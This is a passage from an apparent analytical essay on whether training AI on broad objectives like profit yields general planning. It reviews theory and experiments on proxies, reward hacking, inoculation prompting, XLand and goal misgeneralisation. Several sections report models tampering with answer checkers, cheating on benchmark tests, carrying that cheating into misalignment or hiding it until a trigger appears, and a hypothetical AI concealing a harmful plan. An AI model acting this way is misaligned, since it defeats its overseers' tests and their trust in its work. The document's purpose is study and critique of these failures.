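An extra hour of promotions adds 1/a and the charge subtracts 0.025, so the system stops at 40 hours. That leaves 60 hours for the regulars and gives the owner 7.78, almost the maximum of 7.82. The owner needs only a rough idea of what an hour is worth elsewhere to set the charge. Any figure from 0.0125 to 0.05 leads to between 20 and 80 hours of promotions and keeps her value at about 7.4 or more.

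She does need to know to charge for hours. A charge for staff time won't stop the system from delaying the supplier's invoice, because the delay takes no staff time. Drexler suggests training models on large collections of human opinion to predict which effects people would disapprove of, then using them to flag problems and restrict other systems. This would cover many effects that nobody listed. But a model of approval is also learned, and other systems can learn to exploit its errors during training.

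His conditions also exclude the open-ended pursuit of profit, which he regards as dangerous too. His reply defends strong optimisation of bounded tasks, such as restocking the milk, but not optimisation of a whole company for profit.

Shah doubted that the reply covered even all systems with bounded training. In his 2019 summary he objected to the sharp line Drexler drew between learning and performance. Some systems keep learning while in use, and a trained system with an external memory could plan without the training algorithm. Two years later he said he agreed with this objection even more. A system could make a harmful plan, read up on the subjects involved and wait until the plan was likely to work, without first practising it and failing where developers could see.

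Current models fit Shah's description better than they fit the bus and the racing car. Coding agents read files, keep notes and plan over many steps. They also have many abilities that any one task doesn't need, although Drexler expected optimisation to remove these. An owner can still apply Drexler's other restrictions by giving a very broad model one job, a small budget and no access to the bank account.

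Dividing the work between bounded services doesn't remove the risk. One service could spend an hour writing a plan and another could carry out each step, with no long-term goal in either, and the plan could still include something harmful. Shah granted this in discussion, but thought that a problem in a written plan would be easier to deal with than one inside an agent, because a person could read the plan and reject it. This safeguard doesn't work if the owner approves every plan without reading it.

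### Whether greater capability makes it worse

A humanoid robot with random settings in its control network will probably fall over and stay there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares it with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function. The second robot's competence would lead to catastrophe, because it would rearrange the world into whatever state scored highest, and very few such states would be good for people.

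Their theorem concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how a system brought them about. It gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about what people really want if a highly capable system is to stay above a safety threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ ε)

I is the information in bits. V is the safety threshold on a scale of true value, and ε is slightly above the expected value when a capable system maximises an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε, and it grows as ε approaches zero. The quantity p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might meet. A small p increases the bound because the designer must specify which outcomes are acceptable when the preferred ones turn out to be impossible.

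With V at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person who picks the better of two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is about 24 times as many as Anthropic used to keep its assistant helpful in the experiment with broad principles. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

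These huge numbers depend on the main theorem's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing customers dislike sour milk doesn't help predict whether they dislike rotten fish. The researchers argue that the bound stays about as large when groups of outcomes share the same value, assuming the outcomes in a group are all equally attainable. That seems wrong for broad groups. Nearly any competent system could bring about some year in which no customer gets food poisoning, even though none could bring about one exact year of shopkeeping down to the last sale. For groups that broad, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

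The information can also come from any source. If a language model scores the outcomes, for example, the proxy draws on everything the model learned about human preferences in pretraining, which is far more than any developer could collect in comparisons. The theorem shows how much depends on generalisation, but it doesn't show that a safe criterion is unattainable.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Take a system that maximises

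λ · (proxy reward) − KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where λ sets how strongly it pursues the proxy. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some value of λ will do better than the starting policy, as long as there was room to choose between equally promising starting policies. Developers already train language models with a penalty of this form, and a larger λ has the same effect as a smaller β in the usual formula. It is also the counterpart of Holmström and Milgrom's weaker bonus. But the proof only establishes that a suitable λ exists. A developer would still have to find it, and would be under commercial pressure to go past it.

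Experimental results are mixed on whether reward hacking gets worse as systems become more capable. In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues built faulty proxy rewards for simulated environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes their conclusion that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. *SpecBench* found the opposite trend in language models, with the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests shrinking as models improved.

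*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines how models passed tasks on five benchmarks for agents. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the rate of reward hacking generally rose from one generation to the next. The largest increase was on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, where Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in at least one attempt on 12 of 49 tasks and Claude Fable 5 did so on 36. The researchers describe the rise as a trend in the records and don't claim that it measures a property of the models, because the test conditions offered different opportunities to cheat.

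These findings are compatible because *SpecBench* measures how well the finished program works, while the other count concerns how a model passed the tests. A better model may understand a specification more fully and also find a gap in the tests more quickly when it can't solve the problem. Greater capability can therefore reduce the harm from ordinary misunderstandings but increase the harm from models deliberately exploiting faulty tests.

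These failures are far from catastrophic. A program that passes its tests by cheating is a defective product, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix them. Such cases would matter more if a model that learned to cheat on tests also learned to behave badly elsewhere.

### What a faulty reward teaches

Some of this behaviour carries over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained small models on a puzzle in which they could earn the reward by tampering with the program that checked their answers. They then gave the models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where cheating meant writing code that fitted only the visible tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after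 reinforcement learning. Because the two tasks called for different tricks, the researchers concluded that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit proxies.

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses could lead to misaligned behaviour outside the training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces this independently in a simple, publicly available environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Models that learned to hack the reward did worse on separate tests of misalignment. Repairing the environment so that the hack no longer worked reduced the effect, as did leaving the fault in place and changing the instruction the model received during training.

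This remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it with supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on solutions to programming problems that all passed the visible test by writing the expected answer into the code. With ordinary instructions, the model learned to cheat in the same way. In other runs, they added an instruction to write code that would pass the visible test and fail on everything else. When tested without that instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than it did after training with ordinary instructions. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, even though all the solutions it was trained on were cheats.

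Wichers and colleagues think the instruction keeps the model from learning to cheat when nobody has asked it to. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The model still learned useful habits, such as correct syntax and following instructions, from the bad examples.

The examples were equally bad whichever instruction came with them, yet the model learned different things from them. This is a serious problem for the claim that a wrong criterion is enough to make a capable system unsafe. In the corner shop example, a developer might tell a system during training that it is playing a game in which only the final balance counts. The system could become good at forecasting and pricing, and then behave differently when the owner of a real shop asks it to run the place well. These experiments did not test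 anything so ambitious.

The method is also fragile. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers to mathematics problems. Telling it to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction far less effective. *Shallow Beliefs* describes an attempt to get the same protection by training a model on artificial documents meant to change what it believed about reward hacking. Tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but misalignment spread anyway. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the bad behaviour, which then returns when a prompt contains the right trigger.

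A developer also has to know what to ask for. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern in the ratings, instructions that described the pattern precisely worked better than vague ones. A developer can't write an equally precise instruction for a fault that no one has noticed, such as a year-end balance that ignores the invoice due in week 53.

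## The argument that broad objectives produce general planning

The argument for broad objectives treats the training objective as practice, which might be useful even if the objective poorly defines what the developer wants. For example, a year-end balance that ignores an unpaid invoice is a poor definition of a well-run shop. But a system trained to raise that balance in thousands of simulated shops may learn to forecast demand and to give up money now for more later. Its developer could then give it a different goal. The argument has four premises.

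1. A broad objective such as profit is easy to score.
2. A simulation can supply enough trials to learn from.
3. A system can do well in a rich simulation only by planning in a general way.
4. The planning transfers, meaning that the system also gets better at goals it did not train on.

Profit is easy to score because a simulator already tracks income and spending. The number of trials looks manageable too. If a language model takes two seconds over each decision, a simulated year of 7,300 decisions lasts about four hours. A thousand copies running in parallel would simulate about 5,900 years a day and make a billion decisions in a little over three weeks.

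But a system that makes a billion decisions in a simulator learns how the simulator works. If simulated customers buy milk according to a formula, the system learns that formula. Some business simulations are now fairly detailed. In *CEO-BENCH* (2026), an agent runs a startup for 500 simulated days, setting prices and starting research projects while a competitor improves its product and the economy moves through cycles. Others are much simpler. Skyfall AI, a company that wants to build an AI chief executive, first tested its system on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a game about running a theme park, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*.

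Whether a simulation requires planning depends on how much it varies. Suppose a freezer costs $3,000 and earns $5,000 in every simulated shop. The system learns to buy a freezer in its first week, which takes no planning. Now suppose the freezer earns $5,000 in half of the simulated towns and only $1,000 in the other half. Always buying and never buying both gain nothing on average, but a system that works out which kind of town it is in gains an average of $1,000 per shop. Variation therefore rewards calculation, but it also rewards any simple rule that gives the same answers, such as buying a freezer whenever the town's name ends in "-on-Sea", and such a rule may be worthless outside the simulator.

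### Ngo's chief executive

Ngo's 2019 reply to Drexler mentioned training agents in simulated worlds only briefly. He developed the idea in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), which contrasts two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on its experience of other tasks. His main example of generalisation was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word and then did very well on many other language tasks without further training. He saw the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because people can divide work into tasks in many ways.

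Ngo expected task-based training to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, perhaps even in much of medicine and law. His example of a job it could not teach was that of a chief executive, who sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the company's industry, culture, competitors and government, and on how all of them will change over decades. Ngo thought it virtually impossible to produce large amounts of training data by simulating so much of the world. There are also far too few real executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps on much simpler tasks.

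In the best-known early statement of the argument, Ngo rejected one of the premises as it applies to companies. He did not rule out training a system directly on an executive's work after enormous effort, but he expected general systems to arrive well before that. He described training a system instead on other tasks with plenty of data, for example by rewarding it for following instructions in a simulated world that might look nothing like an office. The system could pick up planning and learning skills there, then adapt quickly to running a company. This version of the argument does not require a realistic simulation of a business, but it depends almost entirely on those skills transferring to the new job.

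Ngo's evidence for transfer was that people evolved and grew up doing things very different from their adult work, yet manage that work by reusing skills they already have. *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* compares this to exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one use later serves another. Jeff Bezos, for example, built Amazon without first practising on thousands of similar companies. This is good evidence that such transfer is possible, but weak evidence about which training produces it. Ngo considered that a particular feature of the ancestral environment, such as a social arms race, might have been necessary, though he thought developers could probably recreate most of the candidate features artificially.

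*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* also argues that if many AI services turn out to need similar faculties, one system with all of them would be more efficient than many systems that each have a copy. People, for comparison, use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. The single system would be more efficient still if it could pick up new tasks without retraining.

Ngo was more cautious about whether intelligence brings planning with it. He regarded agency, which includes making and following plans, as a set of capabilities that training has to select for. The *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes his warning that an inflexible agent might emerge in an environment where one initial plan is usually enough. A simulated shop in which the same opening moves always win would be such an environment, even if it stocked many products.

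Ngo's example of GPT-2 also complicates the case for profit as an objective. Its developers trained it on existing text with an objective that a program can score exactly, so they needed neither a simulation nor a reward for acting. The objective was broad and of almost no interest in itself, but it still produced abilities that people wanted, which supports the general pattern of the argument. However, this success, the clearest available to Ngo, came from predicting what people had written, and it was in language tasks, which are fairly different from planning a business.

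### Reward is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton put forward a much bolder version in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and remember where things go, and it might do better if it could persuade children to make less mess.

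The strangest example in "Reward Is Enough" is an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. In a rich enough world, the agent would have reason to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles. According to this argument, the abilities come mostly from the difficulty of the environment, so almost any reward would do if the world were complicated enough, even one for pebbles nobody wants. Profit would just be a convenient choice.

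The hypothesis can be read as a claim about explaining intelligence or about engineering it. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, presents it as a proposal that maximising reward may be enough to understand intelligence. The argument for broad objectives needs the engineering claim that developers who train a system on one reward will get general abilities in a reasonable time. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so reward could be enough in principle and still take more trials than anyone can run.

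In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless. He complained that the paper repeats the claim instead of giving specific evidence, and treats its consistency with the solutions we observe as support. This seems a fair criticism of the explanatory claim. If every ability a squirrel has counts as serving the squirrel's reward, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. The engineering claim is easier to test, because a developer can train an agent on one reward and then see what else it can do.

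Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language, imitation or generalisation, among other things. He called the attempt to explain them this way a *reductio ad lucrum*, a reduction to profit. His denial about generalisation is the most relevant to general planning. Even if a system running a shop learned everything it knows because this raised its profit, that would not explain why the knowledge should help it plan a school timetable.

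Vamplew and colleagues also noticed that Silver and his co-authors, in the 2021 paper, preferred one cumulative reward to formulations designed for special cases, and counted objectives specified by a person in the loop among those cases. Having a person specify the objective is hardly a special case for a system that is supposed to take new goals from its users.

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in 2025 with *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, lists the four features they expect of future agents. The agents will live in long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act and observe in their environment as well as through dialogue, plan in ways that need not resemble human reasoning, and get their rewards from the environment instead of from "human prejudgement". A step that is useless or even harmful in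 the short term may still contribute to success later.

When the shop owner reads two plans for December and picks one, the choice is a prejudgement, whereas the takings in January are a consequence. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what a system can learn, because the system is never rewarded for a strategy that its judge fails to appreciate. Profit from real customers avoids this limit, but profit in a simulated shop depends on what a programmer assumed about customers, which is also a kind of prejudgement. The broad-objective argument relies on simulation for the number of trials and on consequences for the quality of the reward, and it is difficult to have plenty of both.

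In the 2025 essay, a single fixed reward also no longer has to serve every goal. If a user asks an agent to improve her fitness, the system could choose a reward based on measures like her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and adjust it in response to her feedback. This is more practical than rewarding an agent for collecting pebbles, but a person or model still has to decide what to measure for each goal.

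Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build what he calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the superlearner will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Their firm is an investor in the company, and the announcement describes an ambition rather than a result.

### Exploring a building before choosing a destination

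Theoretical work has answered more clearly the narrower question of whether a system must have a fixed objective while it learns to plan. Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Max Simchowitz and Tiancheng Yu studied this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

Suppose a robot is in a building with ten rooms and four doors in each. Some doors are unreliable. For example, the lobby's east door leads to the office nine times in ten and otherwise swings back. At first, nobody gives the robot a destination. It explores, deliberately visiting rooms that are hard to reach, and records how often each door leads where. When someone later asks it to go to the workshop, it works out the best route from these records. When someone asks it to go to the kitchen the next day, it can plan the route from the same records.

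However, the robot can't plan a route until someone names a room. It can't determine whether the east door or the west door is better, because neither is better for every destination. Choosing a plan therefore requires a goal, although the map doesn't depend on one.

The researchers proved that this two-stage method works in any finite environment of the standard kind, and they bounded its cost. The number of practice runs grows roughly as

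S² · A · poly(H) / ε²

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, and ε how far the final plan may fall short of the best one. The term poly(H) stands for some fixed power of H. After this much practice, the robot can produce a near-optimal plan for any number of rewards that someone supplies later, without exploring again. The researchers also proved that no method can manage with far fewer runs in general.

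When the robot knows its destination from the start, the practice it needs grows with S instead of S². A robot that only ever goes to the workshop needs one number for each door, rating how good it is for getting there, but a robot that may have to go anywhere needs a probability for every room each door can lead to. In the building, S²A is 400 and SA is 40, so leaving the goal open requires roughly ten times as much practice.

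This result supports the argument for broad objectives by refuting the idea that a system can learn nothing useful about planning until someone specifies what the planning is for. But it also weakens the argument, because it means that general planning does not strictly require a profit reward. A robot that explores for its own sake builds a more complete map than one that is always looking for the money.

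A business has too many possible situations to explore in this way. A shop with 100 products, each at one of ten stock levels, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states of its shelves alone. A learner has to ignore most of them, and its objective determines which ones. The *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* makes this point when it calls the initial goal a "complexity-reducer" that gives direction to an agent's understanding of its environment. A system trained to make a profit would learn a great deal about suppliers and prices but little about anything that didn't affect profit. Those gaps in its knowledge would matter as soon as someone asked it to pursue another goal.

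### What competence at many goals implies

In *General Agents Need World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that is good at many goals has, in effect, learned a predictive model of its environment. They also proved that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

The proof is easiest to follow as a series of bets. Suppose each milk delivery to the shop arrives spoiled with probability p, and the observer doesn't know p. The observer gives the system the goal of either pressing a green button and then having at most k of the next 200 deliveries arrive spoiled, or pressing a red button and then having more than k arrive spoiled. A competent system presses whichever button gives it the better chance. When k is 0, it presses red. As the observer raises k, the system eventually switches to green, and a perfect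 agent switches when k is close to 200p. If the system switches at k = 20, the observer can infer that p is about 10%.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Say that on every goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With n deliveries, the error in the estimate of p is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 3 percentage points for 200 deliveries and 10 points for 20 deliveries. The agent's choices on longer goals therefore reveal a more accurate model. The paper shows that no such conclusion follows for agents that care only about the next step.

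The theorem makes strong assumptions: the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, its rules stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A real shop doesn't meet them, since competitors hide their plans, tastes change, and a bankrupt shop stays bankrupt. "Model" here means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. The agent need not contain anything like a simulator that it consults before acting.

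More important for this dispute, the theorem shows that competence at many goals requires a model of the environment, whereas the argument for broad objectives has to show that training on one goal produces competence at many. A system that only ever maximised profit could do so through a large set of good habits, and the theorem would not apply to it. If a profit-trained system is good at many long goals in a new setting, though, the theorem implies that it has information about how that setting works. If its training simulator had no pensioners, its information about pensioners must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from pretraining on text.

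### Drexler's alternative and his concession

A system that learns a broad model of the world would be consistent with Drexler's view. In the seventh chapter of his report, he accepts that open-ended training can build skills for bounded tasks and that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence. He adds that human-like competence does not imply human-like goals, but that this kind of training still brings its own risks.

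Drexler thus concedes much of the premise about transfer, since a developer need not have specified the bounded task during practice. He still rejects the step from there to one integrated system with one broad aim, which he thinks would offer no compelling value beyond what a set of focused components already provides.

He defended this in correspondence with Shah. Direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning are probably sparse, he wrote, because of the structure of the tasks, not the limits of human minds. Using the same component in different systems is already a form of transfer, and the component's safe behavior can carry over too. Shah suspected that the sparseness does reflect human limits, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this. A reader of their exchange suggested connecting the inner layers of a network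 that plays Mario to those of a network that translates Greek, to test whether training makes any use of the connections.

Profit doesn't solve this problem for the advocates of broad objectives. A profit objective can unite forecasting, pricing and negotiation because each makes money, but it gives a system that runs a shop no reason to learn ancient Greek, one of the examples in Drexler's original question about the reward function.

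Shah predicted that integrated systems would overtake services only in the kinds of situations they had trained on. He agreed that the structured collection of services would generalise better to unfamiliar ones. Transfer to new goals means handling unfamiliar situations, so on Shah's own view it is not the integrated system's main advantage.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, criticize the goal of generality more directly. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every possible problem, and argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on a limited set of tasks. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern to learn. Running a shop and running a school belong to a tiny fraction of those problems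 and have a lot in common, so the theorem itself doesn't rule out transfer between them. Their argument about limited resources is better, since the resources a system uses for pricing aren't available for timetables.

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend adaptability in place of generality, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. They expect it to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, and from world models, which it can use to plan for tasks it has never practised. Their view of transfer is close to Ngo's, but unlike Silver, they expect the transferable part to come from prediction, without a broad reward.

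### Whether long-term goals help an executive

In a 2022 essay on whether AI could take over the world by superior strategy, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned the value of general planning. They compared a company run by an AI chief executive with long-term goals of its own to one run by a human executive who uses AI tools that each have a short-term goal, such as forecasting next month's sales. They doubted that the AI executive would have much of an advantage, because the world is noisy and looking further ahead adds little beyond some point.

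Suppose the assumptions behind a plan have a 90% chance of surviving each month. The chance that they all still hold is about 28% after a year and about 2% after three years. Even a brilliant plan for the third year would then be nearly useless to the shop owner, who would do better to plan a few months ahead and revise often. Training a system on three-year profits would mostly reward it for luck.

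Some long-term choices don't depend on detailed forecasts, though. A reputation for fairness is useful in most possible futures, and a system trained only on monthly results might never learn this. Barak and Edelman's tools would not learn it either, but the person using them might already know it.

They also pointed out that chief executives are not the people with the very highest cognitive ability, which suggests that such ability has limited value in the job. A critic replied that this inference is poor because boards choose executives for many qualities at once, and because a comparison among humans covers only a narrow range of ability. He also doubted their suggestion that people could extract short-term modules from a system that pursues long-term goals and use those instead. He thought no one had shown how to do this even in principle, and their example from chess engines did not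 persuade him.

If Barak and Edelman are right, general planning may be real but have less commercial value than its advocates expect. However, their argument is about advantage at the top of a company. It does not address whether a system that plans three months ahead for any goal would be useful, as it presumably would be to most owners of small shops.

### What profit leaves to the designer

Tallinn and Ngo observe in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that people delegate complex tasks, such as running a company, without specifying each action. The argument for broad objectives applies this idea to training. With a broad objective, nobody has to write separate rewards for ordering, pricing and answering complaints. But the resulting reward is precise and incomplete, and developers end up building much of what it leaves out into the simulator.

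Suppose the shop's newspapers sell badly but bring in pensioners, and dropping the newspapers saves $60 a week. If 40 pensioners then leave, each worth $1 of profit a week, the shop gains $20 and a system trained on profit learns to drop the newspapers. If the programmer makes the simulated town slightly more sociable, so that each pensioner who leaves takes along a neighbour also worth $1, the shop loses $20 and the system learns to keep the newspapers. The reward function is the same in both cases. The programmer determined the result by deciding how much people in the town talk to each other, perhaps without thinking about newspapers.

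Similar decisions determine whether late payment annoys suppliers, whether an inspector ever visits and what happens after the last day of the year. An owner who couldn't define a well-run shop would have to specify a realistic town instead. This may well be easier, since people can look up and measure facts about towns, but it is still specification and takes more than one line.

Training that teaches a system to plan may also teach it goals and other tendencies. The *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes Ngo's concern that an agent which always earned rewards for accumulating resources might internalise the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible". The models in *Countdown-Code* that learned to tamper with a checker carried a general tendency to cheat into a different kind of task, so unwanted behaviour can transfer as well as useful skills. Drexler is right that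 competence doesn't, in principle, bring a particular set of goals with it, but whether this holds for a given system depends on how its developer trained it. If a system has only ever pursued profit, nothing in its training has separated the skill of planning from the goal of making a profit.

A developer who wanted the system to learn only the planning could vary the goal. She might reward it for profit in some simulated shops, for low waste in others, and for closing in good order by a set date in the rest, telling it each time which goal to pursue. She would then have to write a reward for each goal.

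## Experiments on training in games and simulated worlds

A program can generate goals and their rewards together, so a developer who wants to vary the goal doesn't have to write every reward by hand. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this in a simulated world called XLand to test whether practice on a huge number of games would produce an agent that could play games it hadn't seen in training.

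### Generated games with exact rewards

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand as a 3D landscape of floors and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, and up to three players. A program lays out each world. It also builds each player's goal from simple conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow cube" or "I can see the opponent", joined by "and" and "or". The reward at each step is

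r = 1 if the goal is satisfied, and 0 if it is not

A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and an agent's total reward is roughly the number of steps in which its goal was satisfied. In hide and seek, the seeker gets a reward of 1 for each step in which it can see the hider, and the hider gets 1 for each step in which it is out of sight.

A shop simulator could generate goals in the same way from conditions such as "there are at least 20 cartons of milk in the fridge" and "no invoice is overdue". If each goal combined three conditions and required each to be true or false, twenty conditions would give 9,120 different goals, all of them exact. XLand's breadth likewise came from its enormous set of tasks. Its agents did not have to interpret vague objectives, and none trained on a single broad objective such as profit. The experiment tests whether practice on many exact goals transfers to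 new ones.

A program kept selecting games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current level. Early in training, agents also earned rewards for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. Without these aids, agents learned nothing useful, even with many tasks to train on.

The final agent, which had trained on about 700,000 games, was tested on 11,746 tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. It earned some reward in every task that a person could have solved, although reward on a single step out of 900 was enough to count. A comparison on some hand-written tasks is more informative. An untrained agent that practised one of these tasks for half an hour scored about 9% of the highest conceivable reward, while the general agent scored 39% without any practice and 77% after the same half-hour. Its earlier training had carried over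 to new games within XLand.

The evidence that the agent had learned to plan is weaker. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp available. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the edge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues note that the throwing could have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving things around when stuck. In a puzzle that required putting three cubes in the right order, the agent shuffled them for most of a minute before it found the answer. It failed tasks that required several ramps in sequence.

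It also failed when a chasm lay between it and its target, because it fell in and could not get out. None of its training worlds contained a pit without an exit, and the researchers suggest that it behaved as if it could never be trapped. Similarly, a system trained in simulated shops that never go bankrupt might take on debt as if it could never go bankrupt.

### Learning the rules during the game

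DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover the rules of each game as well as pursue the goal. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an extended XLand in which objects can react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. This rule can be hidden from the player. AdA got several tries at the same task and kept its memory between them, but its parameters stayed fixed. It earned a reward only while its goal was satisfied.

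AdA learned from scratch, with no text. Its main single-player version trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. That much play would take more than a century at the speed of the game. DeepMind tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and it improved with more tries on over 80% of them. On 30 other tasks that people designed, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players did.

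The researchers also compared agents of the same size that trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents with the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the difference was greater for larger agents. This supports the idea that varied practice produces adaptable behaviour. But AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

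The reasoning behind Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that an agent that succeeds at so many goals should have a good deal of predictive information about its world, though XLand's players see less of their world than the theorem requires. That information would be about XLand, and neither study tested whether its agent was any better at work outside the simulator. The studies therefore support transfer to similar games but leave open whether the training transfers to unrelated work.

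### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can carry its skills into a new setting and use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids enemies and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

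The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the reward correctly specified that goal. But in every training level, running to the end earned the same score as getting the coin, so training could not favor one over the other.

The success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved, but it probably picked up most of those coins because they lay in its path. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

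The same could happen with a system trained to increase profit. If every simulated shop that makes more money also grows, the system may learn to pursue growth instead. In a town that is losing people, it might then competently open a second branch and bankrupt the owner.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often when its position varied more during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, and in its experiments, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level. But the designer still has to realise that the coin's position matters. In a simulated economy, many things rise and fall with profit, and designers may not think to separate them from profit during training.

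XLand offers some evidence that varying the goal itself also works. On 500 tasks, Stooke and colleagues changed their agent's goal in the middle of a game, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when it started a game with the new goal. Each goal had only a single condition, and the other players stood still. Even so, the agent was not tied to one goal, probably because its training had rewarded many.

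The coding models that Gui tested in 2026 kept looking for ready-made answers where there were none. This is a looser parallel, because their training had probably rewarded the habit itself.

### Language models that play games

A language model already has knowledge from outside the game, so game training might improve its other work. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a negotiation game. They received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training included no mathematics problems.

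The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives the average score across the eight benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
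| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains, including 10.5 points in mathematics and science from training on three small games, all went to base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from habits that any sensible later-stage training would teach, such as working steadily towards an answer and giving it in the expected form.

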